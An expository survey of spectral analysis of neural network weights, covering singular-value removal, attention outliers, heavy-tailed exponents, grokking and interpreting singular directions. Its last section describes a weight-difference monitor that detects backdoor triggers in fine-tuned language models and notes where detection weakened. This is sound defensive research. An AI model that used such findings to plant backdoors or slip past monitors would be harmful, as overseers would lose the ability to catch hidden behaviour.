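Removing part of a spectrum can harm a network even if the network stored nothing there during training. *Small Singular Values Matter* shows this in an appendix experiment with two small image classifiers. One was fully trained and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other had its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, so that only the later layers could learn, and it reached 46%. The researchers then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until these had lost 80% of the sum of their singular values. Accuracy fell to 50% in the fully trained network and to chance level in the one with frozen layers.

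The frozen early layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had adapted to the particular random mixture they passed on and failed when it changed. A related comparison used networks whose weights had moved by different amounts during training. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values had a negligible effect on a network trained in the usual way, with 53% accuracy, but significantly harmed one trained in the lazy regime, which had started at 44%. Removal therefore measures how much the rest of the network depends on a direction. Showing that training produced the direction requires separate evidence, such as an outlying singular value, an overlap with the data or a comparison with the initial weights.

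### Outliers in attention weights

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) surveyed attention matrices more broadly, across 11 language models, and tested the outliers by removing them. They report that in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 singular values in each query matrix are outliers, as are 1,392 in each value matrix. They also report about 1,490 outliers in each attention-output matrix of Llama 3, although Staats and colleagues found none in block 10 of the closely related Llama 3.1.

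The threshold accounts for many of the reported outliers. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix, this puts the upper edge of the noise at twice that median, whereas the Marchenko-Pastur law puts it at about 6.1 times the median. With the lower threshold, about 31% of a random square matrix's singular values would count as outliers, and they would account for about 72% of the sum of squares. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, that is nearly 1,290 outliers, not far below the 1,392 reported for Llama 2's value matrices. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is approximate but describe the discrepancy as slight.

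The same problem affects one of their main findings, that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models whose heads share keys and values. The average count falls from 1,392 in Llama 2 to 219 in Llama 3. But Llama 3's value matrices have only 1,024 singular values, and the threshold would flag about 13% of them, or nearly 140, in a random matrix of that shape. The drop would be even steeper between random matrices with the shapes used in the two models. Their finding that query matrices have the most outliers is probably sound, since Staats and colleagues found the same after setting the edge differently.

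Dewage and colleagues then set all 112,458 supposed outliers in the attention weights of Mistral 7B to zero. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing on three tests: from 81.4% to 25.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage; from 62.7% to 26.9% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions; and from 82.3% to 50.8% on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Because the values removed were the largest third of the attention spectrum, the experiment can't show that genuine outliers are special.

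For comparison, the researchers removed randomly chosen values from below the threshold, but in other models. Removing as many of these values from Llama 2 as it had outliers lowered its HellaSwag accuracy from 76.0% to 71.0% and its MMLU accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9%. Removing the same number of smaller values takes away much less of the matrix, so we should expect milder damage. A fairer control would remove values with the same total size as the outliers.

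The most informative result came from Llama 3's value matrices, where removing just 7,013 singular values below the threshold reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%, about chance, and HellaSwag accuracy from 82.1% to 64.9%. Removing 47,676 such values from the attention-output matrices lowered MMLU accuracy by only 5.4 points. The low threshold doesn't weaken this finding, because any value below it is also below the true edge. The model clearly depends on part of the spectrum that looks random. It remains unclear whether the model learned that part or only adapted to it, and the researchers tried only one random selection.

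Dewage and colleagues also looked for coordinates of the residual stream with unusually large weights in many layers. In Llama 2, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 1512 in all 32 attention-output matrices. This regularity is striking because in principle no coordinate of the stream is special. They suggest that such coordinates may serve as communication channels, but their evidence is correlational because they identified the coordinates by the size of the weights and did not disable them individually.

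### Attention sinks as outliers in activations

Random matrix theory can also serve as a null model for activations. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) applied it to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is often a sink. The softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

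If a head's attention weights form a matrix A, with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it attends to, and the value vectors form the rows of a matrix V, the outputs are the rows of Y = AV. Kim and colleagues analyse the covariance between positions, C = YYᵀ/d, where d is the length of a value vector. If the value vectors behave like independent noise with variance σ², the expected covariance is

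E[C] = σ² Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ,

where aⱼ is column j of A. A sink has a column full of large entries, so it adds a strong rank-one pattern to C. If the pattern is strong enough, it produces an outlier whose eigenvector resembles the sink's column.

In a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, the sink columns account for 64% of the squared length of the leading eigenvector, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Rescaling every feature to the same variance beforehand reduces the share to 6%. Randomly reassigning the value vectors to different positions, with the attention weights held fixed, raises it again to 20%, which suggests that the alignment comes from the attention pattern rather than from an unusual value vector at the sink.

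Kim and colleagues could weaken the sinks with a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies each coordinate of a head's output. They trained pairs of models with Pythia's architecture. The two models in each pair were identical except that one had the gate and a slightly smaller MLP layer to offset the gate's extra parameters.

| Measurement | 410M, no gate | 410M, gate | 2.8B, no gate | 2.8B, gate |
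|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.147 | 0.011 |
| Largest eigenvalue relative to the edge | 18.4 | 12.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 |
| Share of variance above the edge | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Effective rank | 89 | 153 | 111 | 185 |

The gate almost eliminates attention to the first token, yet the largest eigenvalue falls by only about a third and remains more than twelve times the edge, so sinks are evidently not the main source of these outliers. Under the null model, outputs at different positions are independent, which is unrealistic for attention. A head that attended evenly to all previous tokens would have no sink, but its outputs at neighbouring positions would be nearly identical, which would also produce large outliers.

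The gate also changes everything the model learns during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks. A more targeted calculation removed the directions of sinks other than the first token from the covariance matrix, which lowered the leading eigenvalue by about 19% in both Qwen and Pythia. This calculation altered only the covariance matrix, not the running model, so it can't show whether the model's predictions depend on those directions.

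Attention sinks often coincide with tokens whose vectors in the residual stream are extremely long. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues (2025) linked these long vectors to the weights. They approximated a layer's modules by a single matrix and found that its leading right singular vector triggers the long vectors. Kim and colleagues found that gating makes these vectors much shorter. In Qwen, the largest coordinate in the residual stream averaged 11,840 without the gate and 87 with it.

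Losing this structure did not appear to harm the models. The gated 410-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 28.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 29.5 for the ungated one, and its average accuracy on eight other tests was about one point higher. A network can thus develop very large outliers that a slightly different network does not need. Removing them from the first network could still harm it, because its later layers learned to work with the sinks in place.

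## What do heavy-tailed spectra tell us about a layer?

Counting outliers requires an edge that separates them from the bulk. Many trained layers have no clear edge because their largest singular values thin out gradually. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's approach, heavy-tailed self-regularization, describes how quickly this tail thins out in each layer with an exponent, α. They use α to judge a model's quality without running it on any data.

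### From a spectrum to an exponent

For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the method uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. It assumes that above a cut-off λ_min their density follows a power law,

p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 4, one in a thousand eigenvalues above the cut-off is more than ten times the cut-off. If α is 2, one in ten is. Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes every eigenvalue but not α, so α measures the shape of the tail, not its size.

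Martin's open-source program WeightWatcher fits α to every layer. *SETOL* sorts layers into six phases according to the result.

| Phase | Spectrum | α |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko-Pastur bulk | Not used |
| Bulk plus spikes | Bulk with a few outliers | Not used |
| Weakly heavy-tailed | Power-law tail | Above 6 |
| Heavy-tailed | Power-law tail | 2 to 6 |
| Very heavy-tailed | Power-law tail, sometimes cut short | 1 to 2 |
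| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Not used |

The scheme is descriptive, and its divisions vary. *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning* (Mahoney, 2025) has a single heavy-tailed phase but adds two intermediate ones, one in which outliers begin to emerge from the bulk and another in which the bulk starts to spread. According to *SETOL*, 80 to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6, and within that range a smaller α tends to accompany a better model. Above 6, too little of the tail is left for α to be informative.

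The boundaries come from random matrices whose independent entries have heavy tails. If the probability that an entry exceeds t falls as t^(−μ), the density of its square x falls as x^(−(μ/2 + 1)). When μ is small, the largest eigenvalues come mainly from the largest entries, so α = μ/2 + 1. This formula works reasonably well in finite matrices for μ below 2. For μ between 2 and 4, the fitted α can be anywhere from 2 to 6, depending on the matrix's shape. The entries of trained matrices are usually closer to a Laplace distribution, which has no heavy tail. *SETOL* therefore attributes the heavy-tailed spectra to correlations between entries and uses the random matrices only as an analogy.

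### How the cut-off changes alpha

WeightWatcher chooses α and the cut-off together, using a method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman published in 2009. It tries many possible cut-offs. If k eigenvalues lie above one of them, the estimate is

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For each candidate cut-off, the program then computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the fitted power law and the actual eigenvalues. It keeps the cut-off with the smallest distance.

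The formula returns an exponent whether or not the tail is a power law. Suppose the density of a spectrum falls off as e^(−λ), which is not heavy-tailed. A cut-off of 1 gives an α of about 2.7, a cut-off of 2 gives 3.8 and a cut-off of 4 gives 5.8. All three would put the layer in the heavy-tailed phase. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance should reveal the poor fit, but a higher cut-off leaves fewer eigenvalues to compare. With a cut-off of 4, only about 75 of 4,096 remain.

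Thamm and colleagues, using the related Hill estimator, concluded that the largest singular values in their image classifiers do not in general follow a power law. *SETOL* responds to another failed attempt to find power laws by arguing that the researchers probably hadn't estimated α and the cut-off jointly. Joint estimation removes the analyst's discretion, but it doesn't always identify one clear cut-off. In *SETOL*'s own example, a layer of the image classifier VGG19, two cut-offs with clearly different exponents fit almost equally well, and Martin and Hinrichs describe such cases as not uncommon. A slight change in the weights could then switch the chosen cut-off and change α abruptly.

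### Why alpha near 2?

*SETOL* tries to use statistical physics to derive the link between α and generalization, a network's performance on new data. It treats the trained layer as a teacher, T, and considers all student matrices S whose spectra have the same general form. The overlap between a student and the teacher is R = SᵀT/N. The layer's squared quality is the average of Tr(RᵀR) over the students, weighted towards those that overlap strongly with the teacher.

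To compute this average, Martin and Hinrichs replace S with its correlation matrix A = SSᵀ/N and keep only the directions in the tail. The average then becomes an integral with a known limit for large matrices, and the squared quality becomes a sum with one term for each eigenvalue in the tail. After choosing a formula for the tail and making further approximations, they obtain α and a related measure, α log₁₀ λ_max, which also depends on the largest eigenvalue, λ_max.

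Changing variables from S to A would normally introduce a factor that depends on the determinant of A. The factor disappears if the tail eigenvalues multiply to 1, or equivalently

Σᵢ ln λᵢ = 0.

A tail with the eigenvalues 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125 satisfies this condition. Doubling every weight would multiply each eigenvalue by four, which would violate the condition but leave α unchanged. The condition is therefore meaningful only for a chosen normalization of the weights.

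In their derivation, Martin and Hinrichs start from a linear model and assume that layers contribute independently to the network's performance, that everything useful for generalization lies in the tail, and that the determinant condition holds. They single out α = 2, which does not follow from the derivation, because earlier studies associated it with the best models and because they found that the assumptions about the tail and the determinant hold best when α is at or slightly above 2.

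For an eigenvalue density proportional to λ^(−α), the variance becomes infinite when α falls to 3, and the mean when α falls to 2. *SETOL* instead says that the variance becomes infinite when α falls below 2. The mean eigenvalue equals the mean squared weight, so α = 2 corresponds to μ = 2, where independent entries would lose their finite variance. Below α = 2, a few eigenvalues account for most of the total. This makes 2 a natural boundary, but doesn't explain why a layer at the boundary should generalize best.

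### Grokking and its reversal

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly long before it does well on new data. Prakash and Martin kept training well after performance on new data had improved, to see whether the improvement would last. They trained the small digit classifier described earlier and a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

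| Measurement | Before generalizing | At its best | After the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, α of first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Digit classifier, α of second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Addition, mean α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition, accuracy on new sums | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition, mean correlation traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The digit classifier was most accurate on new images after about a million steps, and its accuracy had fallen to about 50% by ten million. Chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for the sums, so both networks kept much of what they had learned, although Prakash and Martin describe both declines as collapses to chance.

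The addition model supports the prediction that α should be near 2 when a network generalizes best. The digit classifier, with an average α of 2.9, supports it less clearly. After that point, α fell in the digit classifier and rose in the addition model. The rise took α almost back to its value before the addition model generalized, so α alone could hardly distinguish a network that had not yet generalized from one that was losing the ability. Prakash and Martin interpret the low α as overfitting and the high α as forgetting. They also warn that the late fits are unreliable because correlation traps, the outliers that remain after shuffling a layer's weights, distort the tail.

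The traps gave a more consistent signal. In both the addition model and the digit classifier, they appeared only as the decline began; in the classifier, α fell below 2 somewhat later. Prakash and Martin found the same pattern in an eight-layer transformer that had to combine two invented facts to answer a question. Because the traps coincided with the decline in all three cases, they can be used to detect it without test data, but not to predict it.

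Prakash and Martin compared these signals with four others in the digit classifier. The share of inactive neurons rose both before and after accuracy began to fall. Neither a measure based on the sizes of the weights nor the network's sensitivity to deleting a tenth of them showed anything distinctive. The Euclidean norm of the weights, a measure of their total size, grew throughout the main run, so it didn't mark the change either. But in another run with differently scaled weights, the norm stayed at about 17 until the decline and then rose to an average of 28, so it carried some information there.

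To test whether individual traps mattered, Prakash and Martin replaced them one at a time with random vectors. Most replacements either reduced accuracy further or had little effect. They call a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes accuracy in either direction, so a harmful trap is one the network depends on, and removing it may make the network worse. Their late-stage digit classifier labelled almost every image of random noise as a 5, and replacing the trap direction in its first layer greatly reduced its bias towards 5 on real digits. This intervention links a direction to a behaviour, which α and the number of traps cannot do.

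### Does alpha track quality?

Most of the evidence outside these small experiments comes from comparisons of published models. *SETOL* cites an analysis of hundreds of image and language models in which measures based on the tail's shape predicted trends in accuracy better than the alternatives. Martin and Mahoney took part in the main studies behind this claim, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

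The best measure also depends on which models are being compared. *SETOL* recommends the average α for versions of one model that differ only in regularization, and the α measure that includes λ_max for models of different sizes. For transformers, it reports that the quality of the power-law fit is often a better guide than the exponent. An analyst who tried all three measures and reported only the most successful would overstate how well spectra predict performance.

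Training settings also affect the tail. In experiments that Mahoney describes, a small image classifier developed heavier tails as the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) fell from 1,000 to 5. Batch size can also affect generalization, so this result alone doesn't count against using α to compare models. But if a setting changes α more than it changes accuracy, comparisons between models trained differently will be misleading.

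Prakash and Martin found an unusual number of layers with an α below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these layers may harm performance in unpredictable ways, but they didn't test this, and the finding could equally mean that the threshold of 2 doesn't apply to such models. They acknowledge that a poor model can have a layer with an α near 2, and that some very well-trained models have layers with an α far above 2.

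We should also expect exceptions because α can change even when the function a network computes does not. Many networks use the ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function. Doing this with widely varying factors for different neurons would change the spectra of both weight matrices, and therefore α. Training doesn't choose these factors arbitrarily, so α may still be useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways.

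### Where do the tails come from?

Mahoney compares several possible origins of heavy-tailed spectra. The simplest is that the weight matrix has heavy-tailed entries, but trained weight matrices generally don't. Another is the Kesten mechanism, in which repeated multiplication by random factors produces a power law even if the factors vary only moderately. Randomly choosing training examples could affect the weights this way, but according to Mahoney it would also produce heavy-tailed entries. A third is that the network inherits a power-law covariance spectrum from its training data, which can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries.

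Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney proposed the fourth in 2025. They model training as a compromise between reducing the loss and staying close to the initial distribution. From this they derive a probability density for the matrices of features that a network learns. With a simplifying assumption about the eigenvectors, the density of the eigenvalues is

q(λ₁, …, λ_N) ∝ Πᵢ λᵢ^(−a) e^(−b/λᵢ) × Πᵢ<ⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N).

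The last product makes it unlikely that two eigenvalues lie close together, and κ sets how strong this repulsion is. In ordinary random matrices κ grows with N, which gives the spectrum sharp edges. If κ stays finite, a tail appears. When an eigenvalue λ is far above the others, its difference from each of them is close to λ, so the product contributes about λ^κ and the density falls as λ^−(a − κ).

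Mahoney interprets a small κ as a sign of strong structure in the eigenvectors and argues that a smaller κ makes the tail heavier. This holds if the ratio γ = (κ/2)/(a − κ/2 − 1) stays fixed, which requires a to fall along with κ. If a stays fixed instead, a smaller κ makes the tail lighter.

For weight matrices, Mahoney uses the model's distribution for 1/λ, which eventually falls off exponentially. On this account, a weight spectrum resembles a power law only over a limited range, and the fitted α depends on where that range begins. The theory matched the batch-size experiment, with a finite κ for batches of 100 or fewer, but the researchers fitted κ to each spectrum rather than predicting it. Mahoney's comparison doesn't rule out that weight matrices inherit their tails from the data.

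### Equal exponents, different computations

When the addition model performed best, α was 1.92 for its embedding matrix, 2.00 for its key matrix and 2.17 for the second matrix of its MLP layer. These exponents are nearly the same, although the matrices have unrelated functions. The embedding matrix turns numbers into vectors, the key matrix is used to direct attention, and the MLP matrix writes to the residual stream.

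Prakash and Martin learned more about the computation from a Fourier analysis, which breaks the embedding into waves that run across the 113 numbers. Waves suit this task because adding two numbers adds their phase angles, and the angles wrap around after 113 just as the sums do. Three frequencies' share of the embedding's energy rose from 28% earlier in training to 89% when the model generalized perfectly, then fell to 12% after the decline. This suggests which variables the network uses, which α cannot show. Permuting the rows of the embedding matrix, so that each number received another number's vector, would leave α at exactly 1.92 but make the model get almost every sum wrong.

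## Do the singular directions of one component have a meaning?

An exponent such as α summarizes a layer's singular values but ignores its singular vectors, which determine what the layer reads and writes. Several researchers have tried to interpret these vectors one at a time, using two kinds of evidence. A direction is readable if people can recognize a theme in the words or texts associated with it, and it matters if changing the signal along it changes the model's output. Researchers have found many readable directions but have tested few of them by changing the signal.

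### Translating a direction into words

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms,

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ.

Term k takes the dot product of the input with vₖ, multiplies it by σₖ and outputs that multiple of uₖ. If W is a head's OV matrix or the second matrix of an MLP layer, uₖ is a direction in the residual stream. Multiplying the model's last matrix, the unembedding, by uₖ gives a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens are, for example, "fire", "flames" and "burning", this suggests that the term makes words about fire more likely.

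The bottom of the list can also be informative. Reversing the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves the matrix unchanged, and when an input has a negative component along vₖ, the term's output points along −uₖ. One direction can therefore represent two themes, one at each end of the list.

The first matrix of an MLP layer reads from the stream, so the analyst translates vₖ instead. This assumes that the same directions represent words in the layer's inputs as in the final layer, which is more plausible near the output than in early layers.

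In 2022, two researchers working mainly on GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, made the first broad claim that such lists make sense. They found coherent lists for OV matrices and for both MLP matrices. In one late attention head, different singular vectors gave words for writing, recordings, journals and social media. In another, a single vector had words for fire at one end and ice at the other. Random Gaussian matrices produced no such themes. QK matrices gave much poorer results, perhaps because they often depend on grammar or position. An induction head, for example, works for any token, so we shouldn't expect its QK matrix to have a topic.

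To measure coherence, the two researchers labelled 960 directions by hand, the top 40 from the first MLP matrix of every layer. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its listed tokens shared a theme. The share of accepted directions rose with depth, and most directions in the first few layers failed. The leading direction of a matrix also often failed, because its listed tokens were just very common or very rare ones. Davis Brown reports a similar pattern in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top singular direction tended to respond to a fur or hair texture shared by many classes.

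GPT-3 was then prompted to name a theme for each list and prompted again to check its answer. Across three sizes of GPT-2, about 40 to 50% of MLP directions passed this check in early layers and 80 to 90% in later ones. But the human labels became less favourable as the singular values got smaller, while GPT-3's hardly changed over the first 30 directions. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, which the second prompt only partly corrected. The pass rate for lists from random matrices would be a useful baseline for these percentages.

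A list may also be unreadable because its singular vector has nearly the same singular value as another. The two vectors can then each mix the same two themes, even though the plane they span contains a clear direction for each theme.

To test whether the directions mattered, the researchers subtracted single terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ from the weights. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions from the same head, while removing the ice direction raised it. But removing one direction from one matrix rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which the researchers attributed to processing being spread across many components.

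Features in superposition aren't orthogonal, so singular vectors, which are, need not match them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) investigates when they do, using a small artificial model and theorems that assume each feature is a direction and activations are sums of features. The paper also derives testable predictions from this alignment and confirms them in GPT-2 and Pythia. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes using the singular directions of MLP matrices instead of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained separately to break activations into features.

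### Testing whether a head copies

Lists of tokens show what a head reads and what it writes, but a copying head must also write back the same token that it reads. The eigenvalue test of Elhage and colleagues checks for this. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding, the combined matrix in their test is

M = W_U W_OV W_E.

Column j of M contains the changes in all token scores when the head attends fully to token j. With a vocabulary of 50,000, M has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect. But its rank is at most the head's dimension, so if the head has dimension 64, M has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

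A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own score. The weights usually have both signs, so the combination might contrast singular words with plural ones. Attending to a plural word would then tend to raise the scores of plural words and lower those of singular words. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense in this way, rather than individual tokens.

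The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of M's diagonal entries, which are each token's effect on its own score. If the eigenvalues are positive, the average effect is positive too, but individual tokens can be exceptions. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (5, −4) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Its diagonal entries are 5 and −1, so attending to the second token lowers that token's own score by 1. The test would classify this head as copying even though it copies only one of the two tokens.

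Elhage and colleagues also considered other definitions of copying, such as how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. These measures and their inspection of individual entries broadly agreed with the eigenvalues, which they treat as strong evidence. In a one-layer model without MLP layers, M gives the head's direct effect on the scores, apart from a rescaling by layer normalization. In a deeper model, later layers can amplify or cancel the head's output, so showing that its copying matters requires an intervention.

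### How many directions does a task need?

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, started from tasks instead of word lists. They asked which singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for three of them:

- Indirect objects: the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- Later years: after "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", it should choose two digits that make a later year.
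- Pronouns: it should follow "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

GPT-2's layers add constant vectors called biases, which an analysis of the weight matrices alone would miss. Ahmad and colleagues therefore attached a constant 1 to each input vector and added the biases to the matrices as extra rows or columns. The augmented QK matrix also accounts for the scores that come from combining one token's vector with a bias, or two biases with each other. It has 769 rows and columns but a rank of only 64. The augmented OV matrix has a rank of 65. They decomposed the two matrices of an MLP layer separately because there is a nonlinearity between them.

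Each singular direction then receives a mask mₖ between 0 and 1. In OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

Σₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ(mₖx + (1 − mₖ)x′),

where x is the input on the original prompt and x′ is the input on a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly and has a different answer. A mask of 1 preserves the direction's normal signal, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the signal from the corrupted prompt. In QK matrices, the mask simply scales the singular value, because mixing two prompts inside the softmax could create spurious matches.

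The model's weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the masks to minimize

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σₖ mₖ.

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions p_m are from the original predictions p. The second term pushes masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as kept if its mask ends above 0.01.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and original |
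|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Later years | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 | Not reported |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, which is fair for pronouns, but accuracy on indirect objects fell by nine points. In the task with years, exact match, apparently the rate at which the two models choose the same token, was only one in three. That task has many correct completions, so the masked model could answer differently and still be right. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell how well the remaining directions compare years.

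The chosen directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than directions selected by largest singular value or at random. So the size of a singular value is a poor guide to how important its direction is for a particular task. The mask values were also high in several heads that earlier researchers had identified as part of the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

### Readable directions with masks near zero

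Ahmad and colleagues interpreted three QK directions in head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), which is known for copying names in the indirect-object task, by their contributions to attention scores. One strongly favours the first token of any text, which resembles an attention sink. Another separates names from actions, with average contributions of +3.52 for names such as "Jerry" and −4.44 for verbs such as "gave". The third responds to names, usually more strongly at their first mention. The head appears to combine several functions, although these descriptions come from observing prompts rather than from changing each direction separately.

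Some of the paper's other interpretations are weaker. It describes a direction in head 10.0 as biased towards the indirect object because the direction gives that name the higher score in about 54 to 59% of cases. Chance would give 50% if the choice is between two names.

A clear pattern doesn't guarantee a high mask, as these directions from the tasks with years and pronouns show.

| Direction | Observed pattern | Mask |
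|---|---|---|
| Head 9.1, QK direction 31 | Favours the relevant year digits in 100% of prompts | 1.00 |
| Head 9.1, QK direction 26 | Favours the same digits in 90.9% of prompts | 0.00003 |
| Head 6.9, QK direction 7 | Favours the same digits in 83.3% of prompts | 0.000007 |
| Head 10.9, leading OV direction | Writes towards "her", "she" and "herself" | 1.00 |
| Head 11.7, leading OV direction | Writes towards "herself", "Her" and "her" | 0.00001 |

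The two OV directions have nearly the same word lists, but their inputs differ. In head 10.9, the component of the input along the reading direction averages −0.27 when the correct pronoun is "he" and +0.65 when it is "she". Multiplying this difference by the singular value, 9.15, gives a change of about 8.5 in the output. In head 11.7, the averages are 0.755 and 0.774, so the output changes by only 0.4, even though the singular value is larger, at 22.07. The word list shows what the direction would do if active, but not whether its activity depends on the person's gender.

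The model may still need the direction in head 11.7 even though its mask is near zero. The mask identifies directions whose signal must differ between the original and corrupted prompts. Here the two prompts supply almost the same signal, so the direction still pushes the output towards feminine words even when its mask is zero. Deleting it completely might shift the balance towards "he".

### Swapping the pronoun signal

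Masks show that a set of directions is enough to approximate the model's behaviour, but reveal little about what each direction contributes. Ahmad and colleagues also intervened on the gender-related OV directions. On prompts that called for "he", they replaced the component along each reading direction with its average from prompts that called for "she", and did the reverse on the "she" prompts. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream vector, just before the unembedding.

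On the "he" prompts, the score for "he" averaged 2.53 higher than the score for "she" before the swap and 1.10 lower after it, and 83.5% of the predictions of "he" became "she". On the "she" prompts, the average lead of "she" fell from 2.84 to 1.01, but only 4.7% of predictions flipped. If these directions carried the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt, the swap would have reversed the leads completely. The actual shift was about two thirds of that size on the "he" prompts and one third on the "she" prompts.

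Ahmad and colleagues report perfect flipping, which they achieved by multiplying the change by five. Doubling it flipped all the "he" predictions and 67% of the "she" predictions. These amplified results are less informative than the unamplified swap, because a long enough vector that favours one pronoun will outweigh everything else in the final scores. The unamplified swap is good evidence that the directions contribute directly to the choice of pronoun, but it can't show how later layers use them, because the change comes after the last layer. The study tested only GPT-2 Small, so we don't know whether larger models depend on so few directions.

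### Classifying heads by their QK spectra

QK directions are hard to translate into words, but heads can still be compared by their singular values, without interpreting any direction. One exploratory scheme divides the squared singular values of each head's QK matrix by their mean and puts the results in a 24-bin histogram. A clustering algorithm then sorts the heads into six groups by the similarity of their histograms.

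The calculation is cheap even for very large models. If the query matrix is U_QΣ_QV_Qᵀ and the key matrix is U_KΣ_KV_Kᵀ, then

W_QW_Kᵀ = U_Q(Σ_QV_QᵀV_KΣ_K)U_Kᵀ.

The outer factors leave the singular values unchanged, so the small matrix in brackets is enough to compute them. In Llama 3.1 405B, this matrix is 128 × 128, while the full matrix is 16,384 × 16,384.

In Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, the average histogram of each group was close to a gamma distribution, a curve that either has a single peak or declines steadily. Some properties of the spectra also varied with depth. In the large Llama model, layers 33 to 48 had unusually thin tails. In Mistral 7B, the spread of the histograms fell almost steadily from layer to layer.

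Such groups might help researchers choose which heads to examine together, but no one has yet connected them to particular functions. Six was chosen to make the results easy to display, and the clustering algorithm would return six groups even if the heads varied continuously. A comparison with products of random query and key matrices would show how much of the variation could arise without learning.

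### What did fine-tuning add?

Trained weights contain everything a model has learned, so a recent change can be hard to find among their singular directions. If the model before fine-tuning is available, subtracting its weights removes most of what the two versions share. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, decomposed this difference,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base,

for the attention-output matrix and the second MLP matrix of every layer. They kept the top 20 left singular vectors of each, which makes 40 directions per layer.

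The monitor runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records the smallest and largest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a new text if any token's cosine falls outside its recorded range, and then widens the range. If the texts are independent draws from the same source, the nth text sets a new maximum or minimum for a given direction with probability about 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can fall faster, because one text may set records along many directions at once.

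The method's main test was to detect backdoors, secret trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In most setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered responses, with false alarm rates below 1%. In the exception, a model with several triggers, it flagged only 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the rate was low because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the ordinary conversations. Detection improved greatly when they used different trigger words. The method therefore works best when the new behaviour is rare in normal use.

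In one backdoored model, the most useful direction reported had only the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix. It separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations, which finds the directions of greatest variation, also separated them with 313 triggered examples but failed with 10. Computing the direction from the weight difference required no triggered examples.

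Zhong and Raghunathan also examined models that had undergone unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to suppress particular knowledge. Detection rates for questions about the suppressed topics were 91% for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95.42% for one trained to block harmful content, and 36.21% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security.

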